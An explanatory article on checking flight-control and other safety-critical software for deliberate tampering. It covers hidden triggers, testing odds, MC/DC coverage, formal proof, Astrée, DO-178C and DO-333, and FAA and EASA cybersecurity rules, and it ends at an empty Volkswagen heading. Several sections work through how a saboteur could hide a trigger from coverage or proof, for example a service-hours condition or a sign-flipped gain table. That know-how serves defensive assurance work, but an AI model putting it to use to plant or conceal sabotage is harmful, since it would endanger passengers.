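# Formal verification and testing of safety-critical control software against deliberate tampering

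## How control software can be altered, and what checks can show

Control software reads sensors, computes a response and commands actuators such as motors, valves or an aircraft's control surfaces, often repeating this cycle many times a second. It holds airliners at altitude, meters fuel into car engines and keeps the pressure in chemical plants within limits. Because a mistake in such software can kill people, engineers have spent decades developing ways to check it, from ordinary testing to mathematical proof. Most of these methods are designed to find mistakes rather than tampering, which is a deliberate change to the software, its data or its tools that makes the system do something its users or regulator did not approve. The person making the change may know exactly which checks will be run.

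### The control cycle

An altitude-hold function is about the smallest useful example. ROSACE, an open-source flight controller that researchers use as a shared test case, contains one, which Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, describe in detail. Fifty times a second the function subtracts the measured altitude from the target altitude and turns the difference into a commanded vertical speed of at most 2.5 metres per second. Another function, running at the same rate, compares that command with the measured vertical speed and works out how far to deflect the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft responds, the sensors register the new altitude, and 20 milliseconds later the cycle starts again. In simplified form, with upward speed as positive, the altitude-hold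 function is:

`climb command = k × (target altitude − measured altitude), limited to between −2.5 and +2.5 m/s`

Here k is a constant that the control engineers choose.

In *SoK*, a survey of faults and attacks in systems of this kind, Bulusu (2025) describes the control loop in a general form. The physical system's next state depends on its present state x, the command u and disturbances w, so that xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ). The sensors produce a measurement yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), where v is measurement noise. The software uses its measurements to form an estimate x̂ of the state, then computes the next command from that estimate and a target r, so that uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ).

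An attacker can tamper with the control code, which changes π, or leave π alone and corrupt y. Bulusu's examples of corrupting y include false GPS signals, which give a navigation system the wrong position even though its software is intact, and a sound tone that makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and register rotation that is not happening. If someone makes the altimeter read 100 metres low, the altitude-hold function will take the aircraft 100 metres too high, and an inspection of the code will find nothing wrong because every instruction is exactly as approved.

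Designers usually guard against bad sensor values by duplicating sensors. Bozzano and colleagues gave their controller three copies of each sensor and a voter. When exactly one pair of readings agrees to within a set threshold, the voter takes the midpoint of that pair and ignores the third reading, which masks a single bad sensor. But they were studying noise and hardware failure, and under the same rule an attacker who shifted two sensors by the same amount could make the voter ignore the correct one.

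### From specification to running code

Altered code can enter at any stage between when engineers first state what the function should do and when the processor runs it.

| Stage | For the altitude-hold function | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The precise statement of what the function must and must not do, including the 2.5 m/s limit | Whoever writes or approves the requirements |
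| Source code | A page or so of C | The author, or anyone who can write to the archive that holds the code |
| Compiler and other build tools | The programs that turn the C into processor instructions | The tool's supplier, or an administrator or intruder on the build machine |
| Binary | The finished file of instructions and constants | A distributor, or anyone with access to the server or disk that carries it |
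| Loading | The transfer of the file into the flight computer | A maintainer, or someone who has tampered with the loading device |
| Execution | The program running in memory, cycle after cycle | A remote intruder, or other software on the same computer |

In *A Software Assurance Framework for Mitigating the Risks of Malicious Software*, Ginn (2011) follows roughly this route for aircraft software in finer steps and counts eleven points of entry. Some are easy to overlook. Reviewers may skip the build script, which lists the source files and libraries that go into the product, because they don't think of it as code. Many archives then in use stored file histories as plain text, so an administrator could edit the histories and their timestamps without leaving a record.

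The last two stages can be just as open to tampering. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) examined the core Flight System, the software framework behind more than 40 NASA missions. At start-up, it loads every application named in a script without any cryptographic or origin check, and runs them all in one shared area of memory. Any application can restart the others or reset the spacecraft's clock through ordinary service calls. Vanlyssel and colleagues put a malicious component into a NASA simulator and confirmed in five experiments that it could interfere with functions well outside its own. Hostile code that enters a minor component through an update, a borrowed library or an insider can therefore disrupt a critical function even if that function's own file is unchanged.

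### Is it the approved code, and does it do only what it should?

An identity check tests whether code is identical to the approved version. It usually relies on a hash or a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to the holder of a secret key. A behaviour check tests or proves what the code does, regardless of who wrote it.

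Identity checks work well against people who handle the software after approval. If a distributor or maintainer changes one constant in the altitude-hold binary, the fingerprint no longer matches. But Ginn points out that if the machine doing the comparison is compromised, it can report correct checksums for files that have changed. Every such check therefore depends on a trusted computing base, meaning the hardware, software and tools that must be sound for the security claim to hold.

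These checks do not protect against sabotage by the software's own programmer. SLSA, an open specification for protecting software on its way from producer to user, relies mainly on signed records of where source code came from and how a build service turned it into a product. It states that an attack by a producer who sets out to harm customers "cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls". It also lists malicious changes that look harmless to a reviewer among the threats it does not currently address. If the programmer of the altitude-hold function sabotages it before approval, the approved version will contain the sabotage and carry a valid signature, and the identity check will ensure that every aircraft in the fleet receives that version.

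Ginn offers a partial way round this for software with a long service record. Engineers rebuild the program from today's source code and tools. If the result is bit-for-bit identical to the binary that has flown for years without trouble, then neither the source nor the tools have changed in any way that affects the binary. The comparison does show that the program is unchanged, but the service record is weaker evidence that the original was free of sabotage, because a program containing sabotage that has not yet been triggered would also be expected to behave well for years.

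Unlike identity checks, behaviour checks can expose tampering by the software's own author, but only if it violates a requirement that someone has thought to state. They also cannot detect a file swapped in after the check. A manufacturer worried about both kinds of tampering needs a behaviour check on a particular version, then an identity check to confirm that this version is the one running.

### Testing, and the arithmetic of triggers

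Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It assumes that the cases tried are a fair guide to the rest. That is often reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but a saboteur can break the assumption with a trigger, the condition under which tampered software switches from normal to altered behaviour. Ginn argues that sabotage of tested software needs something like a trigger, since the tests would otherwise reveal the altered behaviour. Ginn's examples are a unit that misbehaves after 200 hours of use and one that misbehaves above 10,000 feet. Kothari, Santhanam and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Cyber-Physical Malware*, add that control software gives a saboteur an unusually wide choice of triggers because it has many sensor inputs, and that a well-chosen trigger can go undetected even in tests that exercise nearly all of the code, as aviation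 rules demand.

In *SAGE*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar give the example of a branch that the program takes only when a 32-bit input has one particular value. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a random test hits the right one with probability p = 1/2³². The chance that N independent tests hit it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to N × p when that product is small. For a million tests, the chance is about 0.00023, or one in 4,300. An even chance takes roughly three billion tests, which is nearly two years of continuous running at one test per cycle and the altitude-hold function's rate of 50 cycles a second.

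A tester who takes the function out of the aircraft and runs it a million times a second can try all 4.3 billion values of one input in about 72 minutes. If a saboteur requires two such inputs to match at once, trying every combination would take about 585,000 years. Triggers can also depend on history. Ginn expects an attacker to avoid a plain altitude threshold, which tests would probably cross, and to wait until the aircraft has spent a certain time above it or crossed it a certain number of times. Test engineers derive their inputs from the requirements rather than picking them at random. This helps them find triggers based on thresholds and limits, but not triggers based on an arbitrary constant that appears in no requirement.

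One countermeasure is to withhold the data that would trigger the tampered code. Ginn suggests that designers not connect a unit to the wire that carries the altitude if the unit doesn't need it. A de-icing controller might lose nothing by this, but it wouldn't work for an altitude-hold function, which has to read the altitude.

Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown, collects the conditions that lead to each branch and passes them to a solver. In Godefroid and colleagues' example, the program adds 3 to its input and fails if the result is 13, and the solver returns 10 without guessing. Their tool, which Microsoft ran on its own products, took 7,706 test cases and less than eight hours to find a serious flaw in the Windows code for animated cursors that extensive random testing had missed. However, the search is seldom complete, because large programs have too many paths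 and the solver cannot handle some conditions.

Symbolic execution has improved quickly. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) introduced small test programs, each with a piece of code that runs only under a condition chosen to be hard for such tools. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, use a language model to write helper code for the difficult parts, such as a routine that recovers an angle from its sine, and then check every resulting input against the original program. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolon*, have an AI agent rewrite the program into a form that is easier to search, and then replay the resulting inputs on the original. Across 32 real-world programs, this raised the number of lines covered by a factor of 3.69 on average. A solver would still be unable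 to find an input that satisfies a trigger comparing a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored value, although a reviewer might well question a hash in an altitude-hold function, which has no obvious need for one.

### Static analysis and proof

Static analysis examines code without running it. The term usually refers to tools that scan for known kinds of programming error, but sabotage need not contain such an error. As Ginn notes, a plainly written instruction to dive at a certain altitude breaks no programming rule, and the tools contain no definition of what counts as malicious. Scanners also performed poorly on accidental errors in a 2004 comparison by Zitser, Lippman and Leek, which Ginn cites. The best two of five tools found 57% and 87% of known memory errors but raised a false alarm every 12 to 46 lines. Newer tools may find errors more reliably, but that would not help them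 detect sabotage that contains none.

Formal verification is stronger than testing because it is a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the three families of methods that aviation guidance recognises: abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive methods such as theorem proving. Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, applied one method from each family to the same flight guidance system.

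Abstract interpretation runs the program on whole sets of values at once, typically ranges. If both altitudes lie between 0 and 15,000 metres, their difference lies between −15,000 and +15,000, and after the limiting step the climb command lies between −2.5 and +2.5. If a hidden branch commands a 40 metre-per-second descent, the computed range stretches to −40 and the tool raises an alarm. This works even when the branch depends on a hash that no solver could reverse, because the tool includes every branch it can't rule out and doesn't have to find the input that triggers it. The ranges may also include combinations that never occur, which causes false alarms, and reviewers can miss a real warning among them. The method also assumes that the stated input ranges are right. Moy and Ledinot report that at the aircraft maker Dassault, abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions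 in flight-control software for Falcon business jets, and deductive proof dealt with the rest.

Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach and, when a property fails, returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure. It suits mode logic, such as a rule that altitude hold never engages without a valid altitude reading. The number of states can grow so large that the tool never finishes. The result also applies to the aircraft only if the model matches the code, and a saboteur who changes the code but not the model breaks that match.

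In theorem proving, an engineer writes a contract for each function that states what must be true of its inputs and what must then be true of its outputs. The tool turns the code and the contract into logical formulas and tries to prove them for all permitted values. The review *Software is infrastructure* (2025) records that Airbus has used this method in place of some unit testing on the A380, A350 and A400M. The proof applies to the source code, so Airbus separately analyses the compiler's output to make sure the proved property still holds after compilation.

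Any of these tools can also fail to reach an answer. Kothari and colleagues list three outcomes: proved safe, proved unsafe with a counterexample, and inconclusive, when the tool crashes or runs out of time. An inconclusive result deserves more suspicion when sabotage is possible than when the only concern is accidental bugs, because a programmer can deliberately write code that is hard to analyse.

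### What a proof covers

The 4.3 billion values that made testing hopeless are no special obstacle to a proof, because it covers all of them together. But a proof detects tampering only if the tampering violates the property being proved. Suppose the property is that the climb command always stays between −2.5 and +2.5 metres per second. If the saboteur's trigger produces a command of −40, the proof fails. If the trigger instead produces −2.5 whatever the altitude error, the aircraft sinks by 150 metres a minute, but the proof succeeds because the command is still within the limits.

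A better specification also requires that the command never point away from the target altitude. This catches the steady descent, but not a trigger that sets the command to zero and lets the aircraft drift. To rule out any change to what the function computes, a contract must fix the output for every input, which in effect restates the formula. Even then, someone could have tampered with the contract or with the value of k written in it.

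A proof about data flow rules out some of these alterations without anyone having to predict the harm they would do. Moy and Ledinot describe checks that an output depends only on the inputs the design lists for it. If the climb command may depend only on two altitudes, a trigger that reads the date or the flight hours violates the rule, however mild its effect. A trigger based on the measured altitude does not violate it, because the function is supposed to read that altitude.

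Requirements about behaviour over time also help. One ROSACE requirement is that, after a step in the commanded vertical speed, the aircraft must come within 5% of the new value inside ten seconds and stay there. Bozzano and colleagues translated this into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or within a deadline. They checked it on simulated flights, which their tools generated to cover chosen combinations of conditions. Although the requirement is mathematically exact, it was checked only on those runs, so a trigger that none of them activated would have gone undetected.

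No formal method can supply a missing requirement. Moy and Ledinot make this point about requirements in general. Kothari and colleagues make it about sabotage, where the analyst must form a specific hypothesis about how the harm could occur before there is anything to prove or refute.

### Watching the system run

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and reports or reacts when a stated property fails. It does not need to find the trigger in advance. If the climb command points away from the target altitude, the monitor can detect this in the same cycle, whatever the cause. But it can detect altered behaviour only after that behaviour has begun, so the method assumes that enough time and height remain to respond. It also assumes that the monitor receives true sensor values and that the tampered code cannot reach the monitor.

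That last assumption can fail in ordinary designs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA research drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers had a proof that the monitors' C code was correct. But the monitors ran as an application on the core Flight System, and Vanlyssel and colleagues found that any application on that system can shut down any other.

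## Airliner software: what certification demands and where tampering enters

An aircraft maker that wants to put the altitude-hold function into an airliner must first convince a regulator that the software is fit to fly. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Developers usually make their case by following DO-178C, guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It lists the evidence a developer must produce about how its engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. It has no procedure for detecting sabotage by one of those engineers, and regulators deal with hostile interference under separate security standards. Some DO-178C checks are still good at exposing sabotage, because they require the developer to account for every piece of code, which is hard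 to do for code that a saboteur has added.

### Evidence in proportion to the danger

A safety assessment first identifies the worst outcome a software failure could cause, and that outcome determines the software's level. Each level has a set of objectives, which are statements the developer must show to be true, such as that the source code complies with its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

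| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

A saboteur has reason to prefer a level D program because its developer does not have to measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Airliner computers that run programs of several levels therefore use partitioning, which gives each program its own memory and share of processor time. The partitioning software must meet the standard of the most critical program it protects. NASA's core Flight System does not separate its applications in this way.

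Traceability is the part of DO-178C most relevant to hidden code. The developer records links in both directions between each system requirement, the software requirements that refine it, the source code that implements them and the tests that check them. For altitude hold, a system requirement to climb gently might lead to a software requirement that limits the climb command to 2.5 metres per second, then to a detailed requirement for a limiting function and a few lines of C. Every line of code should trace back to a requirement, but a branch that waits for a certain date has none to trace back to.

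In practice, people type the trace links into a database, often connecting a requirement to a whole function, so two extra lines inside the function appear to trace to a legitimate requirement. A saboteur could also write a requirement to match the added code. DO-178C allows "derived" requirements, which come from design decisions rather than a higher-level requirement, but the developer must justify each one and pass it to the safety assessors. A saboteur who made altitude hold depend on the date, for example, would have to justify that dependence to a specialist.

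At the higher levels, the independence rule bars the programmer who wrote a function from also devising the tests for its detailed requirements. The rule exists because people tend to overlook their own mistakes, but it also stops a programmer acting alone from planting a trigger and choosing tests that miss it. Two people who collude can defeat the rule, as can one administrator who changes a file after the programmer and the tester have signed it off.

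Configuration control is meant to prevent such late changes. The developer freezes approved versions as baselines, allows changes only against a recorded and approved request, and keeps an index of the exact version of every file and tool used in the product. These records are only as trustworthy as the archive that holds them, and Ginn's warning about administrators who could edit file histories applies here. The software also carries a part number and an integrity check, so a maintainer can confirm that the right file has loaded completely. The check is often a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum designed to detect transmission errors. Anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum, so it offers little protection against tampering unless a digital signature accompanies it.

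### Coverage and the hidden fourth condition

Under DO-178C, testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Statement coverage means every statement ran at least once. Decision coverage means every true-or-false decision in the program came out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each elementary condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

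Suppose that altitude hold engages when the pilot has selected it and at least one of two altimeters is giving a valid reading:

`engage = selected and (primary valid or backup valid)`

There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Selected | Primary valid | Backup valid | Engages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
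| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the primary altimeter, and tests 3 and 4 only in the backup. The outcome changes within each pair.

Three tests cannot show that each of three conditions independently affects the outcome. Suppose each test is a point, and a line joins two points when the tests differ in only one condition and have different outcomes. Each condition needs its own line, and three lines between three points form a triangle. Going around the triangle would change each condition exactly once and still return to the starting values, which is impossible. The same reasoning gives a minimum of n + 1 tests for n independent conditions. A decision with 20 conditions therefore needs at least 21 tests, whereas trying every combination would take more than a million.

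Now a saboteur adds a fourth condition, so that altitude hold stops working once the unit has been in service for 4,000 hours:

`engage = selected and (primary valid or backup valid) and not (hours > 4,000)`

The four tests run on a unit with few hours on its clock. All four give the same results as before and pass, so the testing finds none of the wrong answers.

The coverage tool, however, now finds four conditions in the decision and can show the effect of only three, because no test has changed the fourth. To close the gap, the tester needs a fifth test with the service hours above 4,000. Under DO-178C that test has to come from a requirement, but no requirement mentions service hours. Someone other than the saboteur then looks at the line, because the developer must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is "extraneous", the standard's word for code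 or data that traces to no requirement.

The weaker measures, statement and decision coverage, would have missed the altered line. It is a single statement that runs in every test, and its outcome is sometimes true and sometimes false, so both measures remain at 100%. They would have revealed the change if a less careful saboteur had put it in a separate branch, because the tests would never have run that branch.

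| Where the saboteur puts the trigger | Statement coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate branch with its own instructions | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| As an extra condition in an existing decision | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| In the values of a data table | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

All this depends on running the analysis on the altered version. If someone adds the fourth condition to the archive a week after the measurement, the report on file still describes the program without it. The same is true if a compromised compiler adds the condition to the binary but not to the source. At level A, DO-178C calls for extra verification when the compiler produces instructions that do not trace directly to the source, but this is meant to address what a compiler adds when it has not been tampered with.

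Real projects nearly always have some code that ordinary tests can't reach, such as a guard against a hardware fault that is hard to produce on the bench. Engineers may justify such code by written analysis. A saboteur could make the trigger look like one of these guards and supply the justification. The coverage tool would still flag the line, but whether anyone discovered the trigger would depend on how sceptically a colleague read the explanation.

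### A trigger made of numbers

A trigger need not be a condition at all. In the version of altitude hold described earlier, the constant k sets how strongly the function reacts to an altitude error. Control engineers often vary such a constant with flight conditions. Suppose they divide the range from 0 to 15,000 metres into 100 bands of 150 metres and store a value of k for each:

`climb command = k[band] × (target altitude − measured altitude), limited to ±2.5 m/s`

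A saboteur changes the sign of the number for the band between 11,100 and 11,250 metres. Inside that band, an aircraft slightly below its target descends, and one slightly above it climbs. The change adds no statement, decision or condition to the code, and a single test in any of the other 99 bands executes the line and completes coverage. Testers who pick ten different bands at random have a 90% chance of missing the altered one.

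DO-178C has separate objectives for data of this kind when it is kept in its own file, called a parameter data item file. The developer must verify that the file is correct and complete. Comparing all 100 numbers with the approved list would reveal a change made after approval, and a simple plot would show one value pointing the wrong way. But a subtler alteration could look like a reasonable tuning choice, particularly if the engineer who drew up the approved list also made the alteration. Volkswagen's engineers put the decisive part of their emissions cheating into calibration data, and regulators never saw the car's source code.

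### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, RTCA's supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal verification to meet objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the property could fail. Developers must also justify every assumption behind the proof. Some testing on the real flight computer is still required, because a proof about source code cannot show that the processor and its connections behave as expected.

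When proof replaces tests, there are no test runs from which to measure coverage, so DO-333 substitutes four checks: that the proof covers each requirement fully, that the requirements together are complete, that no unintended data flows exist between inputs and outputs, and that there is no extraneous code. These checks suit the search for sabotage rather well. The data-flow check would catch the condition on service hours. It would miss the altered value of k, which creates no new flow, and tests could easily miss the one band affected. But a proof that the command never points away from the target has to hold in all 100 bands, so it would fail in the altered one, provided the developer thinks to prove that property.

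Airbus engineers design flight-control software in SCADE, a graphical language whose diagrams of connected blocks advance one step per control cycle. *Paths to Property Violation* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, 2010) reports that a generator can produce 90% of the code from these diagrams. Each diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, so a model checker can examine it directly. The engineer draws the property to be checked as another small diagram whose output should always be true, and the tool searches for a sequence of inputs that makes the output false.

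Airbus engineers and French researchers tried this on the A380's ground spoiler function. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown to destroy its lift, and raising them at the wrong moment in flight would be very dangerous. The approach worked, but Bochot and colleagues explain that the tool's counterexample is a single sequence of inputs, which can be hard to interpret and may never occur in a real flight. An engineer can exclude unrealistic sequences by adding assumptions, for instance that the measured altitude never jumps by 1,000 metres between two cycles. That is sensible when looking for accidental errors, but if a saboteur has chosen such a jump as the trigger and plans to produce it with a forged sensor signal, the assumption excludes the sequence that would reveal the tampering.

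The model checker can detect a trigger in the diagram, but not a change to the generated C, the generator, or the hand-written part of the program.

### What Astrée proved about Airbus flight controls

Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot's group developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, works on the C code itself. It uses abstract interpretation to prove that the code has no runtime errors, meaning that it never divides by zero, causes an arithmetic overflow, reads or writes past the end of an array, or uses an invalid pointer.

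Precision is difficult because flight-control code is full of digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining its recent values. A simple filter computes each new value as 1.5 times the last value minus 0.7 times the one before, plus the current input. If the analyser tracks only that earlier values lie between −M and +M, the new value could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M, or 2.2M, before the input is added. The range more than doubles with each cycle, and the analyser soon warns of an overflow that can never happen.

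Astrée avoids this by tracking a relationship between successive values instead of a separate range for each. If x is the latest value and y the one before it, the useful quantity is:

`Q = x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y²`

With no input, one step of the filter multiplies Q by exactly 0.7. The values therefore stay inside an ellipse, and a bounded input can enlarge that ellipse only up to a fixed size. The tool uses that size to calculate a true upper limit for x. The group added such methods one at a time, whenever they traced a set of false alarms to a common cause. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues reported in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) that they had cut the number of alarms on an Airbus program from 1,200 to 11.

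By November 2003, Astrée had proved the absence of runtime errors in the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 with no false alarms. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took an hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary 2.8 GHz PC. The group then adapted Astrée to the A380, whose program had about 350,000 lines. By their account, that analysis took about seven hours in late 2004, again with no false alarms, and Airbus had the result before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

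This proof has some value against outside attackers. Writing beyond the end of an array is a classic way to take over a running program, and the proof rules it out in the code it covers, whatever data arrives. The proof has almost no value against a saboteur who writes the code, because sabotage need not cause a runtime error. An instruction to descend at 2.5 metres per second after 4,000 hours causes no division by zero or overflow, and neither does the altered value of k. Astrée would correctly report no runtime errors in either program, adding a mathematical proof to the evidence in their favour.

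### Security standards and the definition of an attack

Safety assessment relies heavily on failures being independent. If each of two control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A saboteur who gets one altered file loaded into both channels makes them fail together, so the calculation no longer applies. To guard against shared design errors, Airbus runs differently written programs in the command and monitoring channels of its flight-control computers. This also reduces the risk from tampering, because someone would have to alter both programs.

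A separate family of industry documents covers deliberate interference. DO-326 describes the security process that an applicant follows during certification, DO-356 gives methods for carrying it out, and DO-355 covers maintaining the protections once the aircraft is in service. EASA's 2020 guidance recognises the revisions DO-326A, from 2014, and DO-356A, from 2018. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed security rule for airliners, names the documents without revision letters, so the accompanying guidance and each project's certification plan must specify the edition.

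Airliner certification addresses tampering as "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", or IUEI. The FAA uses the definition in RTCA's glossary, which covers events that could affect the aircraft because someone has accessed, used, disclosed, blocked, changed or destroyed information or system interfaces without authority. This includes malware but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. The FAA leaves damage such as cut wires or contaminated fuel to other parts of government.

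The definition applies less clearly to a dishonest programmer. Someone assigned to edit the altitude-hold function is authorised to open the file but not to add a trigger. The FAA's examples of sources of vulnerability include field-loadable software, maintenance laptops, airport gate networks, USB devices and satellite links. All of these are ways into a finished aircraft, not into the office where the code was written.

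The process is a risk assessment. For the altitude-hold function, the applicant asks what an attacker could make it do, such as steering the aircraft away from its assigned altitude without a warning, and how severely that would affect safety. The applicant then identifies the routes an attacker could use, such as an altered file on a maintenance laptop, and assesses how difficult each would be. If the combination of severity and likelihood is unacceptable, the applicant adds protection. For example, the flight computer might accept only files with a valid signature, and only while the aircraft is on the ground. DO-356A also calls for "refutation", in which people try to defeat the protections instead of only confirming that they meet their requirements.

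The weak point here is judging likelihood. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but they have no comparable record of how often a technician accepts a bribe. An attacker who studies the assessment will also choose the route rated least likely.

### Seventeen years of special conditions

The FAA had no general cybersecurity rule when Boeing designed the 787, whose systems were far more closely networked than those of earlier airliners. It used special conditions, which are rules written for a single design when the ordinary regulations do not fit. It has done the same for every new airliner type since, and for relevant changes to older ones. By its own count, the FAA issued 68 sets of cybersecurity conditions from 2013 to 2022, each taking about 170 hours of staff time and costing the agency an average of $13,498.

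The conditions have generally required applicants to isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access or protect them against it, to prevent malicious or inadvertent changes to the equipment and networks needed for safe flight, and to write procedures for maintaining these protections. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how certification works under these conditions. The applicant submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and tests on a prototype must show that the protections work. Where safety depends on the airline's own actions, the airline must also run a network security programme, which is supposed to prevent malicious changes to the aircraft's software for as long as the aircraft flies.

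A working group of advisers from industry and government, including EASA representatives, recommended a single permanent rule to the FAA in 2016, and Congress told the FAA in 2018 to consider it. EASA proposed its version in February 2019 and finished it on 1 July 2020. It covers large and small aeroplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers.

The FAA published its own proposal on 21 August 2024. A new section, 25.1319, would require that an airliner's equipment, systems and networks, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", be protected from intentional unauthorized electronic interactions (IUEI) that could harm safety. The applicant would have to identify and assess the risks, reduce them as necessary, and provide instructions for keeping the protections working. Parallel clauses cover engine and propeller controls. The proposal leaves out small aeroplanes and rotorcraft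 because the FAA considers its existing rules for them sufficient, although it considers the general rules on airliner systems inadequate for the same purpose.

The proposal would leave the security requirements for newly certified airliners much the same. The FAA describes the proposal's substance as current practice, and the benefit it calculates is an administrative saving of about $783,000 in present value over ten years from no longer having to write special conditions.

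Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on 1 June 2026, in the blog post *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions*, that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule on aircraft cybersecurity to the White House budget office for review. GAO still described the rule as proposed in mid-July, and there is no sign that the FAA had issued a final version by early December. A separate proposal that the FAA published in June would also turn frequently used special conditions into permanent rules for airliners, but it does not cover cybersecurity. The changes that Ryan (2026) lists in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* concern such matters as emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and thrust reversers.

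The FAA still issues rules case by case. Its *Special Conditions* (2026), effective on 1 June, apply to Boeing 757-200s that the avionics maker Honeywell wants to modify. The 757 dates from the early 1980s, and its electronic systems had few outside connections. Honeywell's modification would connect them to airline networks, wireless devices, the internet and satellite links. The FAA lists viruses, user errors and "intentional sabotage of airplane electronic assets" among the dangers.

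The regulator therefore explicitly considers sabotage, but the conditions address only a particular kind. They require protection against unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including access that maintenance work makes possible. A trigger in software that Honeywell itself delivers would not come from an unauthorised source. Chemical Facility Security News notes that these conditions are narrower than the 2024 proposal, partly because the FAA usually puts technical detail in a separate document on how to comply.

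### The same clause for drones

A proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight also uses the term IUEI (intentional unauthorized electronic interaction). Section 108.875 would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from such interactions, according to the law firm summary *Hacker No Fly Zone* (Crowell & Moring, 2025). The rule would not prescribe a standard, but the FAA has indicated that one with requirements similar to the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST would probably be acceptable. Crowell & Moring interprets IUEI as including attacks through the software supply chain, which would cover tampering with a component before the manufacturer receives it.

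Operators would also have to limit employees' network access to what their jobs require, withdraw it when they leave, and report security incidents to the FAA within 96 hours of when they occur, not when someone discovers them. That may be workable when a drone goes out of control in front of its operator. But if an intruder alters the software and the trigger lies dormant for a month, the deadline will pass long before anyone knows about the incident.

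The Part 108 rule is further along than the one for airliners. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House had been reviewing the final text since 10 July and that the FAA was legally required to issue it by 7 December.

### No reported attack on avionics

GAO states that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control, monitor and operate an aircraft, but that growing connections between avionics and other systems give attackers more opportunities. The lack of reports deserves some weight because the FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, investigators examine airliner accidents unusually thoroughly, and an attack that brought down an aircraft would be hard to overlook. It is reasonable to conclude that successful attacks have been rare at most, and that isolation,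 certification and the difficulty of the task have so far been enough protection.

A long record of flights without failure is much weaker evidence about hidden tampering than about random failures. At 44,000 flights a day, or about 16 million a year, a year with no random failures would give 95% confidence that their true rate was below roughly one in five million flights. The calculation assumes that each flight is an independent trial, which is untrue if a saboteur has set a trigger for a date next year.

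The finding also covers only tampering that someone has detected and reported. The same GAO report lists weaknesses that attackers have exploited in the aviation sector, including insecure supply chains. It discusses avionics and ground systems together, so the list doesn't show how close anyone has come to an aircraft's controls.

An attacker can also mislead the people who depend on the software without altering it. A second report with the main title *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published by GAO in September 2026, found that outsiders could intercept or forge the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, for example by sending a false cancellation of a clearance.

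GAO compared the FAA's process with seven recognised practices, from defining the system to monitoring it after approval, and found that the special conditions and the proposed rule together match all of them. GAO assessed only whether the right steps exist and did not test whether altered software could get past them.

According to GAO, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires the FAA to revise its certification rules so that software-based systems undergo regular screening for signs of compromise. If the screening only compares installed files with the approved version, it should detect a file that someone swapped after delivery, but not sabotage that was already in the approved version.

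## The Volkswagen defeat device: software written to pass its tests

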